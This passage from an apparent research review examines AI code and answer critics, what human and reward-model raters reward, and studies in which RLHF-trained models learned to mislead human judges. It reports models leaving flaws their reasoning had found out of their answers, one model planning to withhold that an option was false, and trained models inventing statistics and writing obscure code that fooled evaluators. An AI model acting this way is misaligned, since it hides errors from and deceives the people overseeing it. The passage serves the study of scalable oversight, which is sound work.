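Newer work supports the idea that a model can detect that something is wrong without identifying a particular flaw. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict whether the model's step-by-step solution to a mathematics problem would be wrong. Given a random pair of one wrong and one right solution, the most studied probe rated the wrong one as more suspect about 95% of the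 time. The model's own stated confidence averaged 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones.

After the first step of a solution, the probe still ranked such pairs correctly 79% of the time, compared with 59% for a classifier that read the text of that step. Yuan and colleagues report that no error had appeared in the text by then. If so, a critic had no error to point to and could honestly have said only that the solution would probably go wrong. The early result rests on only 89 problems, and some of the signal may reflect how hard a problem is, although wrong attempts generally looked more suspect than right ones even at the same problem.

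The signal also did little to help the model fix its errors. Asking the model to try again when the probe flagged a solution did not improve its accuracy. Even when the experimenters asked for retries only on solutions that were actually wrong, accuracy rose by one percentage point. This kind of warning resembles a doubt about a long argument that nobody can trace to a particular step.

For security flaws, the hidden signal seems much weaker. Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, gave five openly available models 147 pairs of functions, one with a real vulnerability and the other with the fix. Probes rated the vulnerable function as riskier in 61% to 67% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. When the models had to write yes or no, they gave the same verdict on both functions in 72% to 97% of pairs. The written verdicts therefore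 omitted information that the probes detected. But a critic that reported every suspicion based on this signal would raise many false alarms and still could not say what the vulnerability was.

Stronger models seem to do far better on flaws that have a definite location. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) asked 12 models to review 114 pairs of hardware modules, the code that describes a chip's circuits. One module in each pair failed its test and the other passed. Eleven of the models missed at most 3.5% of the buggy modules. Across all 12, 94% of the explanations for correct detections named the real defect. The eleven models could therefore rarely have noticed a bug without reporting it.

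The exception was Llama 3.3 70B, which flagged 74% of the buggy modules but correctly explained the bug in only 41%. It also rejected 41% of the correct modules, so many of its hits were probably guesses. A large gap between detection and explanation may therefore result only from guessing.

In 15 responses, a model gave its verdict first and then argued for the opposite. Gemma 4, for example, approved a module, then explained that the module computed the wrong logical function. Putting the explanation before the verdict raised the accuracy of three weaker models by an average of 8 points. Writing a critique can evidently help a model discriminate, which is another reason critique might beat discrimination on some tasks.

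These results are encouraging about whether critics can name bugs. They are weaker evidence about which bugs critics report, because each buggy module had a known defect serious enough to fail a test, and Mahmud asked only for a verdict and a short reason. The score did not depend on whether a critic put a subtle flaw ahead of an easy one.

### Flaws in the reasoning but not in the answer

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, so one can look for flaws that appear in the reasoning but not in the answer. Chen, Wu and Chang (2026) did this in *RPCBench* with 4,623 requests for recommendations of books, films, news, sports equipment and local businesses. Each request was flawed. For example, a reader might want a book with type larger than 12 points when the catalogue doesn't list type size.

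Seven models produced reasoning that the researchers could read. In about 24,600 responses, the reasoning identified a faulty premise, and in 6,625 of those the final answer did not mention it. The resulting suppression rate is 27%. It ranged from 20% for GPT-5.5 to 31% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and it varied much more with the type of fault:

| Type of fault | What is wrong with the request | Share left out of the answer |
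|---|---|---|
| Underspecified | It lacks a detail or preference needed to choose | 73% |
| Inconsistent | It contradicts itself or the available facts | 23% |
| Boundary | It asks for something the system can't or shouldn't do | 19% |
| Unsupported | It depends on information the system doesn't have | 12% |

The faults that models left out most often don't seem to be the hardest to explain. In one underspecified request, a shopper wanted a weight bench that could hold "my weight and the plates I'm using" but never said how heavy either was. Anyone can understand and confirm that problem in seconds. The models more likely left it out because they could still recommend a plausible bench without knowing the weights. By contrast, a request that omits the type size is harder to answer without admitting that the size is unknown.

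Models left the flaw out of their answers more often when their reasoning was longer. Among the shortest tenth of each model's reasoning texts, 69% identified the flaw, and 56% of the accompanying answers did. Among the longest tenth, 70% of the reasoning texts identified it, but only 39% of the answers did. In some of the longer texts, the model may have considered a doubt and dismissed it. In others, it may have used most of the 6,000 tokens (word fragments) allowed per response, leaving little space for an answer.

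These models were also acting as shopping assistants, and nobody had asked them for criticism. Asking makes a large difference, as *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (Li, Li et al., 2025) found with flawed mathematics problems. Fifteen models reported the flaw 4% to 40.5% of the time when they were only asked to solve the problem, and 53.5% to 77.9% of the time when the prompt told them to check for errors. The largest change was in o4-mini, which went from 4% to 74%, so it could find and describe most of the flaws it had left unreported.

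Instructions can also discourage models from stating flaws they detect. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, presented eight models with 300 false claims, first alone and then inside routine writing tasks. In the tasks, the models failed to correct between 19% and 90% of the claims they had corrected when shown them alone. But the task prompts included an instruction that discouraged unrequested comments, so a model that said nothing was partly following instructions. Each claim also appeared in up to ten different tasks, and the rates may count a claim as uncorrected if the model said nothing about it in only one of them.

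A critic should have less reason to stay silent in this way, since its job is to find fault, but it still has to decide which flaws are worth a reader's time. Occasionally a model's reasoning shows it making such a decision for the reader's convenience. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) studies models that receive misleading hints about multiple-choice questions. In one case, GPT-OSS-120B planned in its reasoning not to state that an option was false, so as to avoid confusion. This is a single case, and it involves a hint rather than a flaw in someone's work. But a critic that reasoned the same way about the timing error would leave it out because it was hard to explain, and a reader couldn't tell from the critique alone that anything was missing.

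## Code critics: what raters rewarded in the CriticGPT experiment

Saunders and colleagues trained their critics only to imitate people. CriticGPT, which McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI published in June 2024, was also trained on ratings from paid contractors. It belongs to the GPT-4 family and is long out of date as a bug finder, but it remains the closest published case of a critic trained on human ratings.

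### How contractors rated the critiques

CriticGPT reads a programming question and an answer, mostly in Python, then quotes parts of the answer and comments on each. Contractors compared four critiques of the same answer at a time. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and answered six questions about each critique, on a scale from 1 to 7:

- Did it point out a particular bug that the contractor already knew about?
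- Did it miss any clear and severe problems?
- Did it contain at least one nitpick?
- Did it contain at least one invented flaw?
- How concise was it?
- How good was it overall, compared with the other three?

The researchers told contractors to give higher overall scores to critiques that were accurate, comprehensive, concise and free of nitpicks. They then trained the critic against a reward model that predicted this overall score, using PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that changes a model in small steps.

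A diagram in the paper illustrates the procedure with a function called `n_lists`, which should create n separate empty lists. A contractor changes its code to `[[]] * n`, which looks equivalent but repeats a single list n times, so an edit to one list appears in all of them. One critique explains this bug, and another calls the name `n_lists` not very descriptive. The choice is similar to the one between the timing and naming comments on the withdrawal function, except that this rater knows about the serious bug, having inserted it.

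### Why contractors planted bugs

Most of the training data came from answers that contractors had sabotaged in this way. After planting a bug, contractors described it as if they had caught it in code review. They were also supposed to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not enforce this rule strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler. Each contractor then ranked three model-written critiques alongside their own description of the bug.

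McAleese and colleagues give several reasons for planting bugs. Raters struggle with obscure claims, they may not notice important problems that a critique leaves out, and style affects their preferences. Many ordinary answers also have no severe flaw, so the critic learns little from critiques of them. The approval model predicts legibility bias when the first two problems are present, and a planted bug removes both, but only for the flaw the rater already knows about.

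The ratings became more consistent. Contractors agreed most about whether a critique had caught the known bug, and less about whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. Without a known bug to refer to, they often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall.

The researchers also trained critics on data without planted bugs. These critics were much worse at finding both planted and natural bugs in automated evaluations, where GPT-4 replaced the human raters. The researchers suspect that inconsistent ratings produced a worse reward model. Legibility bias could also have contributed, if raters without a known bug gave more credit to easy complaints. Collecting more ratings would reduce only the inconsistency, but the paper does not report a test of this or identify the flaws the weaker critics reported.

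Planting bugs is also a limited remedy, because people can only plant bugs they understand. A contractor who has never worked with concurrent programs is unlikely to plant a timing bug. McAleese and colleagues noticed that their contractors sometimes lacked the knowledge a task required, such as familiarity with a particular Python library. Bugs that contractors struggle to understand may therefore be rare among the planted ones, so the critic would get little practice at reporting them.

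### What training improved

On code with planted bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of unaided contractors more than 80% of the time. CriticGPT also caught many more bugs, even though the unaided contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each critique and could run the code. Training helped at every model size the researchers tried. They estimated that ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much pre-training compute to match CriticGPT at catching planted bugs.

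The comparison was closer on natural bugs, which were errors that ChatGPT had made and an earlier contractor had caught. Raters preferred CriticGPT to ChatGPT in 63% of comparisons, and to human critics equally often. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) attributes the preference over ChatGPT partly to fewer nitpicks and fewer invented flaws. If training for rater approval had simply led the critic to make easy complaints, nitpicks should have become more common.

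One published critique shows that CriticGPT still nitpicked. The program was supposed to open files only inside a directory called `/safedir`, but it checked only that the file's path began with those characters, so a file in `/safedir2` would pass. CriticGPT caught this security hole. It then padded the critique by objecting that opening files in read-only mode ignored the possible need to write to them, although the task had not asked for writing.

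CriticGPT also found flaws that a separate detector missed. The researchers trained models to predict whether someone had tampered with a program, much like the discriminators that outperformed critique on summaries. In the 10% of cases where the largest of these detectors was most confidently wrong, critics caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. The researchers concluded that such detectors were not a good measure of which flaws a critic can find.

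Another test used answers from ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated flawless, most of them unrelated to code. CriticGPT critiqued a large sample of these answers, and where it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer using the critique. In 24% of these reviews, the person said the critique had exposed a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of the answers they reviewed that had been rated flawless.

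CriticGPT evidently raised many objections that the first rater had missed and a second rater could accept. But the two percentages come from different sets of answers. The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT claimed to find a problem, and some reviewers may have accepted false claims. The test also doesn't count flaws that neither CriticGPT nor the reviewer mentioned.

These results count against a crude version of legibility bias in which critics trained on ratings drift towards trivia. They are weaker evidence about ratings from people who haven't been told about a bug, because the critic learned mainly from raters who knew about a real one. The researchers also gave raters a description of the bug during evaluation, whether it was natural or planted.

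### What the critic left out

CriticGPT made fewer claims than ChatGPT. When the researchers generated critiques of many lengths for the same answers, CriticGPT's median critique had four comments and ChatGPT's had six. CriticGPT without a search procedure could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT on natural bugs, meaning raters more often thought it had missed a clear and severe problem.

McAleese and colleagues think there were two causes. Training had made CriticGPT more conservative, so its claims were more often correct but it caught fewer bugs. It had also received less training compute than ChatGPT. The approval model predicts the first cause if raters mark down claims they can't confirm.

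To separate the causes, the researchers trained a version of ChatGPT on ordinary chat data for about as long as CriticGPT. CriticGPT without search made fewer spurious claims than this version and wrote more comprehensive critiques of natural bugs. Caution therefore did not make CriticGPT perform worse than a similar model with about as much training. The comparison doesn't show how the critic's choice of flaws changed during training on ratings, which would be a better test for legibility bias.

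According to an appendix, CriticGPT without search "learns to omit many types of error" that were rarer among the planted bugs than among the natural ones. The omitted flaws may not have been the hard and important ones. Planted bugs were more severe on average than natural bugs and harder for people to catch, so a critic that concentrates on errors typical of planted bugs may be missing milder, easier ones. The paper does not report the severity of the omitted types, so they may have included some important ones.

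The shared-list bug in `n_lists` is easy to confirm once somebody points it out, like the hidden flaws in the misleading summaries. A critic could get much better at finding this kind of bug and still avoid reporting flaws that are hard to confirm even with a good explanation. Testing on the natural bugs can't reveal this weakness, because a contractor had already noticed every one of them.

### Catching more bugs means more false alarms

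Throughout the project, critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch any particular bug, and more likely to contain a nitpick or an invented flaw. The researchers compare this to the trade-off between precision (the share of a critic's claims that are right) and recall (the share of real flaws that it reports). They built a search procedure, Force Sampling Beam Search, to choose a point on the trade-off without retraining the critic:

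1. The program forces the critic to quote a passage from the answer, then has it write four different continuations.
2. The reward model scores the four, and the program keeps the best two.
3. The program forces a new quotation onto each of the two and has the critic write four continuations of each. It again keeps the best two, and repeats this step until there have been four rounds.
4. From the 28 critiques produced along the way, the program picks the one with the highest total of reward-model score plus a bonus for each quoted passage.

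In an invented example, a critique with three comments has a predicted rating of 1.0 and one with five has a predicted rating of 0.7. With a bonus of 0.1 per comment, the shorter critique scores higher, 1.3 to 1.2. With a bonus of 0.2, the longer one scores higher, 1.7 to 1.6. Developers can use the bonus to get more comments than the predicted rating alone would favour, and with it CriticGPT became more comprehensive on both planted and natural bugs.

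A larger bonus could reduce legibility bias by making room for the timing comment after the naming comment. But the program counts comments regardless of their importance, so the extra comment could just as well be another nitpick. The search still uses the reward model to select which comments to keep each round, so it may discard the timing comment early if the reward model scores it too low.

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote critiques that were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own but had fewer nitpicks and invented flaws. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own. This kind of editing does little about omissions, since the editor would have to notice the missing flaw without help.

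Newer code reviewers show the same trade-off. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) compares several systems against 1,505 reference comments on code changes. Its own system, which has a separate step for rejecting comments that the code contradicts, had a precision of 25–38% (the share of its comments that matched a reference issue) and a recall of 12–20% (the share of reference issues it found). Claude Code, running on Claude 4.6 Opus or Qwen3.7-Max, had a higher recall of 23–29% but a precision of only 7–8%.

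McAleese and colleagues say they do not know which balance is best for training. To find out, developers would have to collect critique-assisted ratings for each setting, train a coding model on each set of ratings, and compare those models with one trained on unassisted ratings. The researchers considered this too expensive. They assumed instead that catching more bugs leads to better ratings and therefore to better models, so the experiment doesn't measure how useful the critiques are.

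They also explain how the assumption could fail. Critics may remove some human errors but introduce others, and consistent errors in ratings can harm training. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) gives this worry some support. When an AI assistant's factual verdict was wrong, raters who saw the verdict with its evidence and reasoning did worse than raters without help. Legibility bias would be another source of consistent error. If a critic regularly pointed out poor naming but never mentioned timing, the people relying on it would mark programs down for naming and approve programs with race conditions.

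### Bugs with no single location

CriticGPT attaches each comment to a quoted passage, which suits errors in a specific place. McAleese and colleagues warn that real bugs can spread across many lines and may be hard to locate or explain, but they did not investigate such bugs. The answers in the experiment were also short. Those with planted bugs averaged about 400 tokens, and none involved several files.

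The withdrawal function is even shorter, but its timing error belongs partly in this untested group because a rater can't confirm it from the quoted lines alone. A flaw's legibility is most likely to differ from its importance in this group.

The researchers also tried some harder problems from programming competitions. They paired a solution that passed all its tests with one that failed, and gave contractors 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running any code. Critiques from an early version of CriticGPT, without search, made no significant difference. The researchers suspect the critic couldn't find the bugs. They had generated many solutions to get a correct one, but gave the critic only one attempt. If so, the critic lacked the ability to help, and better raters would not have fixed that.

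### Reward models have biases of their own

A reward model may reward things that people don't, though the argument so far has assumed that it matches its raters. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured this mismatch in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. For example, a plain statement that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure became one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". They used 100 pairs of answers for each feature and collected three human judgements per pair.

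Four reward models did worse than chance on both jargon and vagueness, disagreeing with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. Across all five features, people slightly preferred responses with less of the feature (an average correlation of −0.12), while reward models preferred responses with more of it (+0.36).

The training data slightly favored jargon, and the models could have exaggerated that preference. When only one of two answers contained jargon, people had chosen the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements may have drawn fewer penalties because they are harder to prove false.

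These biases could make a critic less legible during training even if every rater preferred clear comments. A clear comment about a timing bug might walk through two overlapping withdrawals. A reward model that overvalues jargon might give a higher score to a comment about a "non-atomic read-modify-write sequence", and one that overvalues vagueness might give a higher score to the advice to "consider concurrency implications". Both are harder to check than the walk-through. The two distortions also needn't cancel out, since a critic can write about a poor function name in jargon too.

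Bharadwaj and colleagues tested general answers, though, whereas CriticGPT's reward model was trained partly on ratings of critiques. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) reports that critics trained on a language model's preferences between critiques often gave thorough analysis but vague suggestions. Because those preferences came from a model, the result does not show what critics would have learned from human ratings.

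More generally, reward models can struggle to separate style from substance. *SteerRM* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, RM-Bench, where many reward models did little better than chance on the hardest style-controlled tests. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the problem by adding training pairs in which the exaggerated version loses. Disagreement with people then fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon. Averaged over all five features, it fell only from 39.4% to 32.5%, and it rose slightly for flattery and list formatting.

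Correcting one bias can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a penalty for long answers. Its answers got shorter, but it expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Without the penalty, the same training barely changed its confidence or accuracy. The researchers also surveyed 30 published methods for correcting such biases and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it had removed a bias rather than replaced it with another.

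A developer who penalised a critic's nitpicks could run into the same problem, because the critic might write fewer of them but present the rest as serious defects. Lamparth and colleagues prove that tests on a fixed set of answers cannot show whether a correction succeeded or only moved the bias. They recommend measuring several features of what the model writes after training. For a critic, these should include the importance of the flaws it reports.

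### Later critics and the severity of what they report

*A Note on Code Quality Score* (Wong, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) describes a code critic that Meta trained on developers' reactions. For about 1,500 code changes, developers gave each issue raised by an early version a thumbs up or down and explained why in comments. The researchers trained a judge model on this feedback and used its scores to create 8,400 preference pairs for training the critic. Each pair compared two issues of the same type, such as two complaints about duplicated logic, so the training could teach the critic which complaint about duplication was better, but not directly whether duplication mattered more than poor error handling.

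The judge and a set of handwritten rules also filtered the critic's output, which raised precision from 13% to 78% but cut recall from 9% to 1.2%. The published figures imply that the reference set contained about 190 issues, so the full system found only about two on average. Wong and colleagues chose this balance because developers wanted valid comments and didn't mind if the system missed some issues. About 60% of developers' reactions were positive.

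This shows that a system can satisfy its users while leaving out nearly everything it could have reported. The experiment can't show legibility bias, because the researchers did not measure how severe the missing issues were. The handwritten rules may also account for much of the loss.

OpenAI came closer to testing for importance with a later code reviewer. For *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), experienced engineers judged the correctness and importance of review comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. Comments from GPT-5-Codex, which OpenAI had trained specifically for code review, were less likely to be incorrect or unimportant than those from GPT-5. If legibility bias had dominated its training, one would expect more unimportant comments. But OpenAI doesn't say that the training used human ratings, and judging a reviewer's comments doesn't show which important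 flaws it missed.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain what they wanted from this reviewer. They define the value of a comment as:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

This formula reduces the value of a hard-to-check comment only by the effort the developer spends checking it, while the approval model removes most of the comment's credit whenever a hurried rater fails to confirm it. Suppose the timing comment is 80% likely to be correct and would save 10, while a false alarm wastes 1. Its value is 7.8 minus the effort of checking it. If the naming comment is certainly correct, saves 2 and takes 0.1 to check, its value is 1.9. The timing comment is worth more unless checking it takes over 5.9.

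Other researchers have started to score severity directly. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) counts a critical finding four times as much as a medium one and eight times as much as a low one, so missing a critical bug lowers a reviewer's score far more than missing a minor one. *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (2026) found that models could list many plausible problems but did not reliably rank them as human reviewers would. Applying such measures to one critic before and after training on ratings would show whether the training had changed which problems it prioritizes.

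Methods that learn from written human critiques can lose the same information. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to compare two answers and rewards its critique for covering key points like those in human critiques. Every point counts equally, so a critique that correctly covers three of four points and omits the fourth scores 0.86, whether the missing point is decisive or trivial.

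Even when raters score importance directly, they need to be able to tell whether the flaw is real. Trębacz, in a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, said that the experienced engineers OpenAI hired still found it very hard to judge comments on code they did not maintain. More than once, Trębacz thought a comment on old code was wrong and learned only after an hour of investigation that it was right. An engineer who rated those comments after ten minutes would probably have counted them as false alarms.

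## Experiments with human judges: convincing explanations that are wrong

A hurried rater may reject a true claim, as Trębacz nearly did, but may also accept a false one because its explanation is convincing. Researchers have studied the second mistake mostly by asking people to judge answers rather than critiques. Some trained a model to win approval and measured whether people became easier to fool. Others did no further training and measured how a model's explanations affect people's judgement.

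### Training a model for approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a model's errors harder to catch. It compared models before and after training on two tasks.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage averaging about 5,000 tokens, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, then had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with access to the passage. In the programming task, the model wrote Python programs to solve difficult problems. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, and could write and run their own tests.

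The researchers knew the truth in both cases. Several people working without a time limit had determined the answers to the reading questions, and each programming problem came with 34 tests on average.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues used two reward models, one trained on human judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so they imitated a human rater. People in a pilot had written only 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, which was nearly as high as the correlation between two people's verdicts (0.63) and higher than the correlation between actual correctness and human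 verdicts (0.49).

Training made people approve of more outputs, but barely improved correctness:

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs that people accepted | Judgements that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

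The third column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, which makes the comparison fairer. With the task-specific reward model, people ended up doing worse than chance. They spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not stopped trying.

The models made up evidence for wrong answers both before and after training. Before training, this evidence was sometimes nonsensical, and an argument might start out defending one answer and drift into defending the other. The arguments were more consistent after training, and the made-up evidence was more convincing. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up statistics, which the judge cited as the reason for agreeing.

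The trained model's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so people relied on tests instead of following the code. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the first test the evaluator wrote.

Evaluators often began by looking for familiar mistakes, such as code that reads past the end of a list, and the trained model made fewer of these. This is the result closest to legibility bias, although it comes from reading examples and concerns the programs themselves rather than critiques of them. If training for approval removes the errors that are easy to spot, the remaining errors will be hard to spot. A critic that had learned to report only easy flaws would then report few flaws in a program that still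 failed most of its tests.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a perfect reward, which they gave only when an answer was correct or a program passed every test. On a sample of 160 questions, correctness improved, but approval rose only slightly or even fell. The reward for the reading task ignored the quality of the argument, so training did not encourage the model to explain its answers well, and its poor explanations led people to mark themselves unsure. On programming, people became more confident, and their confidence better predicted whether a program was correct. False acceptances increased much less than under the imperfect rewards.

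### Problems with the reading experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to extend this work and found serious problems in its code. During training, both reward models for the reading task received only the question, the two answers and the model's argument, without the passage. They could therefore reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it against the passage.

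The model in training also saw too little of each passage, because the code cut passages to about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, and estimated that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable from what remained. When they reran the original training, the model learned to choose the same letter, whether A or B, about 98% of the time. A model without the text it needs can't improve by answering more accurately, so training may make it more persuasive instead.

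They then fixed one of the three settings, the reading task with the general reward model. They gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original setup it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

To find out how much the missing text mattered, Chandna and colleagues removed the passages again but kept their other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The repaired model therefore learned to answer questions because it had the passages, but accuracy must have stopped falling because of the new model or the new prompts. In their summary, the researchers attribute all of the reward hacking (a rise in reward without better work) to the missing text, which this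 comparison doesn't support.

They did not rerun the human study. People might also accept the repaired model's wrong answers more often than before, even though there would be fewer of them. They also did not repair the programming experiment, where they found milder problems. Its code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read. They said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

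Chandna and colleagues agree that, in theory, training on human feedback clearly creates an incentive to mislead people, and they say this has already happened in products trained on users' reactions. But they object to using this experiment as evidence of how strong the effect is in ordinary RLHF.

In its reply, the original team stands by its interpretation. It says it withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate real raters, who don't have time to check a long article. It adds that many training frameworks shorten their inputs, and that it never prompted or directly rewarded the model for deceiving people. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper does not mention these restrictions. That is slightly too strong, because an appendix table lists the reward model's inputs and the passage is not among them. But few readers would notice the omission, and the table doesn't show that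 passages were shortened.

The reply is only partly convincing. A rater with three minutes can skim a passage, search it for a name or check one quotation, so a reward model that never sees the passage has less information than even a hurried rater. But some raters have almost as little information, such as someone who has to judge the timing comment without seeing the rest of the program.

The measurements of human judges still hold after the reanalysis. People accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, even with the passage available. It is less certain that a competent developer would end up with such a model. There is less doubt for programming, because the reward imitated the shallow testing that people really do, and the known faults are smaller.

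The reading experiment would be weak evidence about legibility bias even without the dispute. For most of the questions, the model was given too little of the passage to determine the right answer, so it can't have been withholding it. The repaired version is closer to a case where the critic can find the flaw and the rater can check it. Under the approval model, approval and accuracy should then rise together, and they did.

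### Help that makes people miss more errors

People can become worse at catching errors without any training of the model. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items related to overseeing AI, such as whether a model was being deceptive or an agent's plan was unsafe. Three people judged each item under each condition, and the group's judgement was their most common answer.

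Some people worked alone, while others saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet, each with a short rationale. The researchers shuffled the candidates and hid the model's confidence, hoping that people would defer less to its first choice. In a third condition, Google's Gemini split each question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

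People's overall accuracy was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with Sonnet's candidates and 64.5% with Gemini's subtasks. Accuracy changed much more when items are separated by whether the model had answered them correctly. On items that Sonnet had answered wrongly, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% when people saw its candidates. On items that Gemini had answered wrongly, accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% when people saw Gemini's subtasks. On items that the model had answered correctly, accuracy rose by 7.3 points with Sonnet and 11.5 with Gemini.

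In a batch of 1,000 items, people without help would have corrected about 127 of Sonnet's errors, and people who saw its candidates would have corrected about 71. The second group would also have got about 48 more items right where Sonnet was right, which nearly offsets the 56 fewer corrections. But when people are judging in order to catch the model's errors, the lost corrections matter much more than the extra agreements.

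When Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another candidate on the list was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on the set about deception and 16% on a set about emotional intelligence. They didn't know which candidate Sonnet had ranked first. Sonnet's rationale for the wrong answer may have been more persuasive, or whatever led Sonnet to the wrong answer may have misled people too.

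Some of the extra errors would be serious in practice. People working alone correctly judged 89.7% of the detailed plans that were unsafe. This fell to 81.2% with Sonnet's candidates and 84.9% with Gemini's subtasks, while accuracy on safe plans improved.

The comparison between conditions is observational, so something other than the help may have caused part of the change. The researchers also sorted items by the answer each model gave in a separate test, which wasn't always the advice people saw. On two sets of factual questions, the tested models could search the web but the assistants could not. This may be one reason Sonnet's candidates lowered accuracy by 26.3 points on one of those sets.

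A smaller study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), had a milder result. It showed people a model's top two answers to 122 questions on which the model had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the second gain was not statistically significant. Even so, people who saw the model's outputs adopted its wrong answers more than half the time.

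### How an explanation persuades

Researchers call this problem over-reliance, meaning that people accept a system's advice when they would have done better without it. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, measured how much of it comes from explanations. They used factual claims that people had written to be hard to check, half true and half false. Each of five groups of 16 people got a different kind of help, and every person judged 20 claims. GPT-3.5, which is now very old, wrote the explanations, and its verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

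| What people saw with the claim | Accuracy where GPT-3.5 was right | Accuracy where GPT-3.5 was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages from Wikipedia | 79% | 54% |
| An explanation with a verdict | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and an explanation | 87% | 43% |

People's overall accuracy was almost the same with explanations (74%) as with passages (73%), but they took one minute per claim with an explanation and two and a half with the passages. A rater under a time limit would have good reason to prefer explanations, and would then accept about two-thirds of the wrong ones.

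On these figures, explanations give higher overall accuracy than passages once the model is right more than about 70% of the time. If the model were right 95% of the time, people's accuracy would be about 84% with explanations and 78% with passages. But they would catch only 35% of the model's errors with explanations, compared with 54% with passages. A better model therefore makes explanations look more helpful on average, without making people any better at noticing its mistakes. This assumes that people would respond to a newer model's errors as they did to GPT-3.5's, which may be optimistic if the newer errors are subtler.

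Si and colleagues also asked people how they had decided. Those who correctly rejected a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself. For example, GPT-3.5 called a claim about the death and burial of the American judge Charles Evans Hughes false, then gave details that showed it was true. One reader noticed that the explanation seemed to agree with the claim.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) likewise identifies inconsistencies as a sign of unreliability that affects how much people rely on an answer. Wen and colleagues observed that training for approval made wrong arguments more consistent. If this happens generally, training will tend to remove the sign that readers depend on most when they have no other evidence. A flaw invented by a critic would also be harder to dismiss if the critic described it consistently.

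People relied too much on AI even before chatbots. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports studies with 1,626 people on three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering questions from an American law school admission test. The researchers chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone. Everyone who got help saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. The explanation was a highlighted word or phrase for the reviews, and a short argument written by one of the researchers for the law school questions.

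Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy. On the beer reviews, people scored 89% when they saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when the AI also highlighted the words behind its recommendation. On both the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining only the recommended answer helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. Highlights that a researcher had chosen by hand did not significantly improve on the AI's, so bad explanations were not the whole problem. Carelessness cannot easily explain the result either, because people earned more for correct answers and learned after each review whether they had been right.

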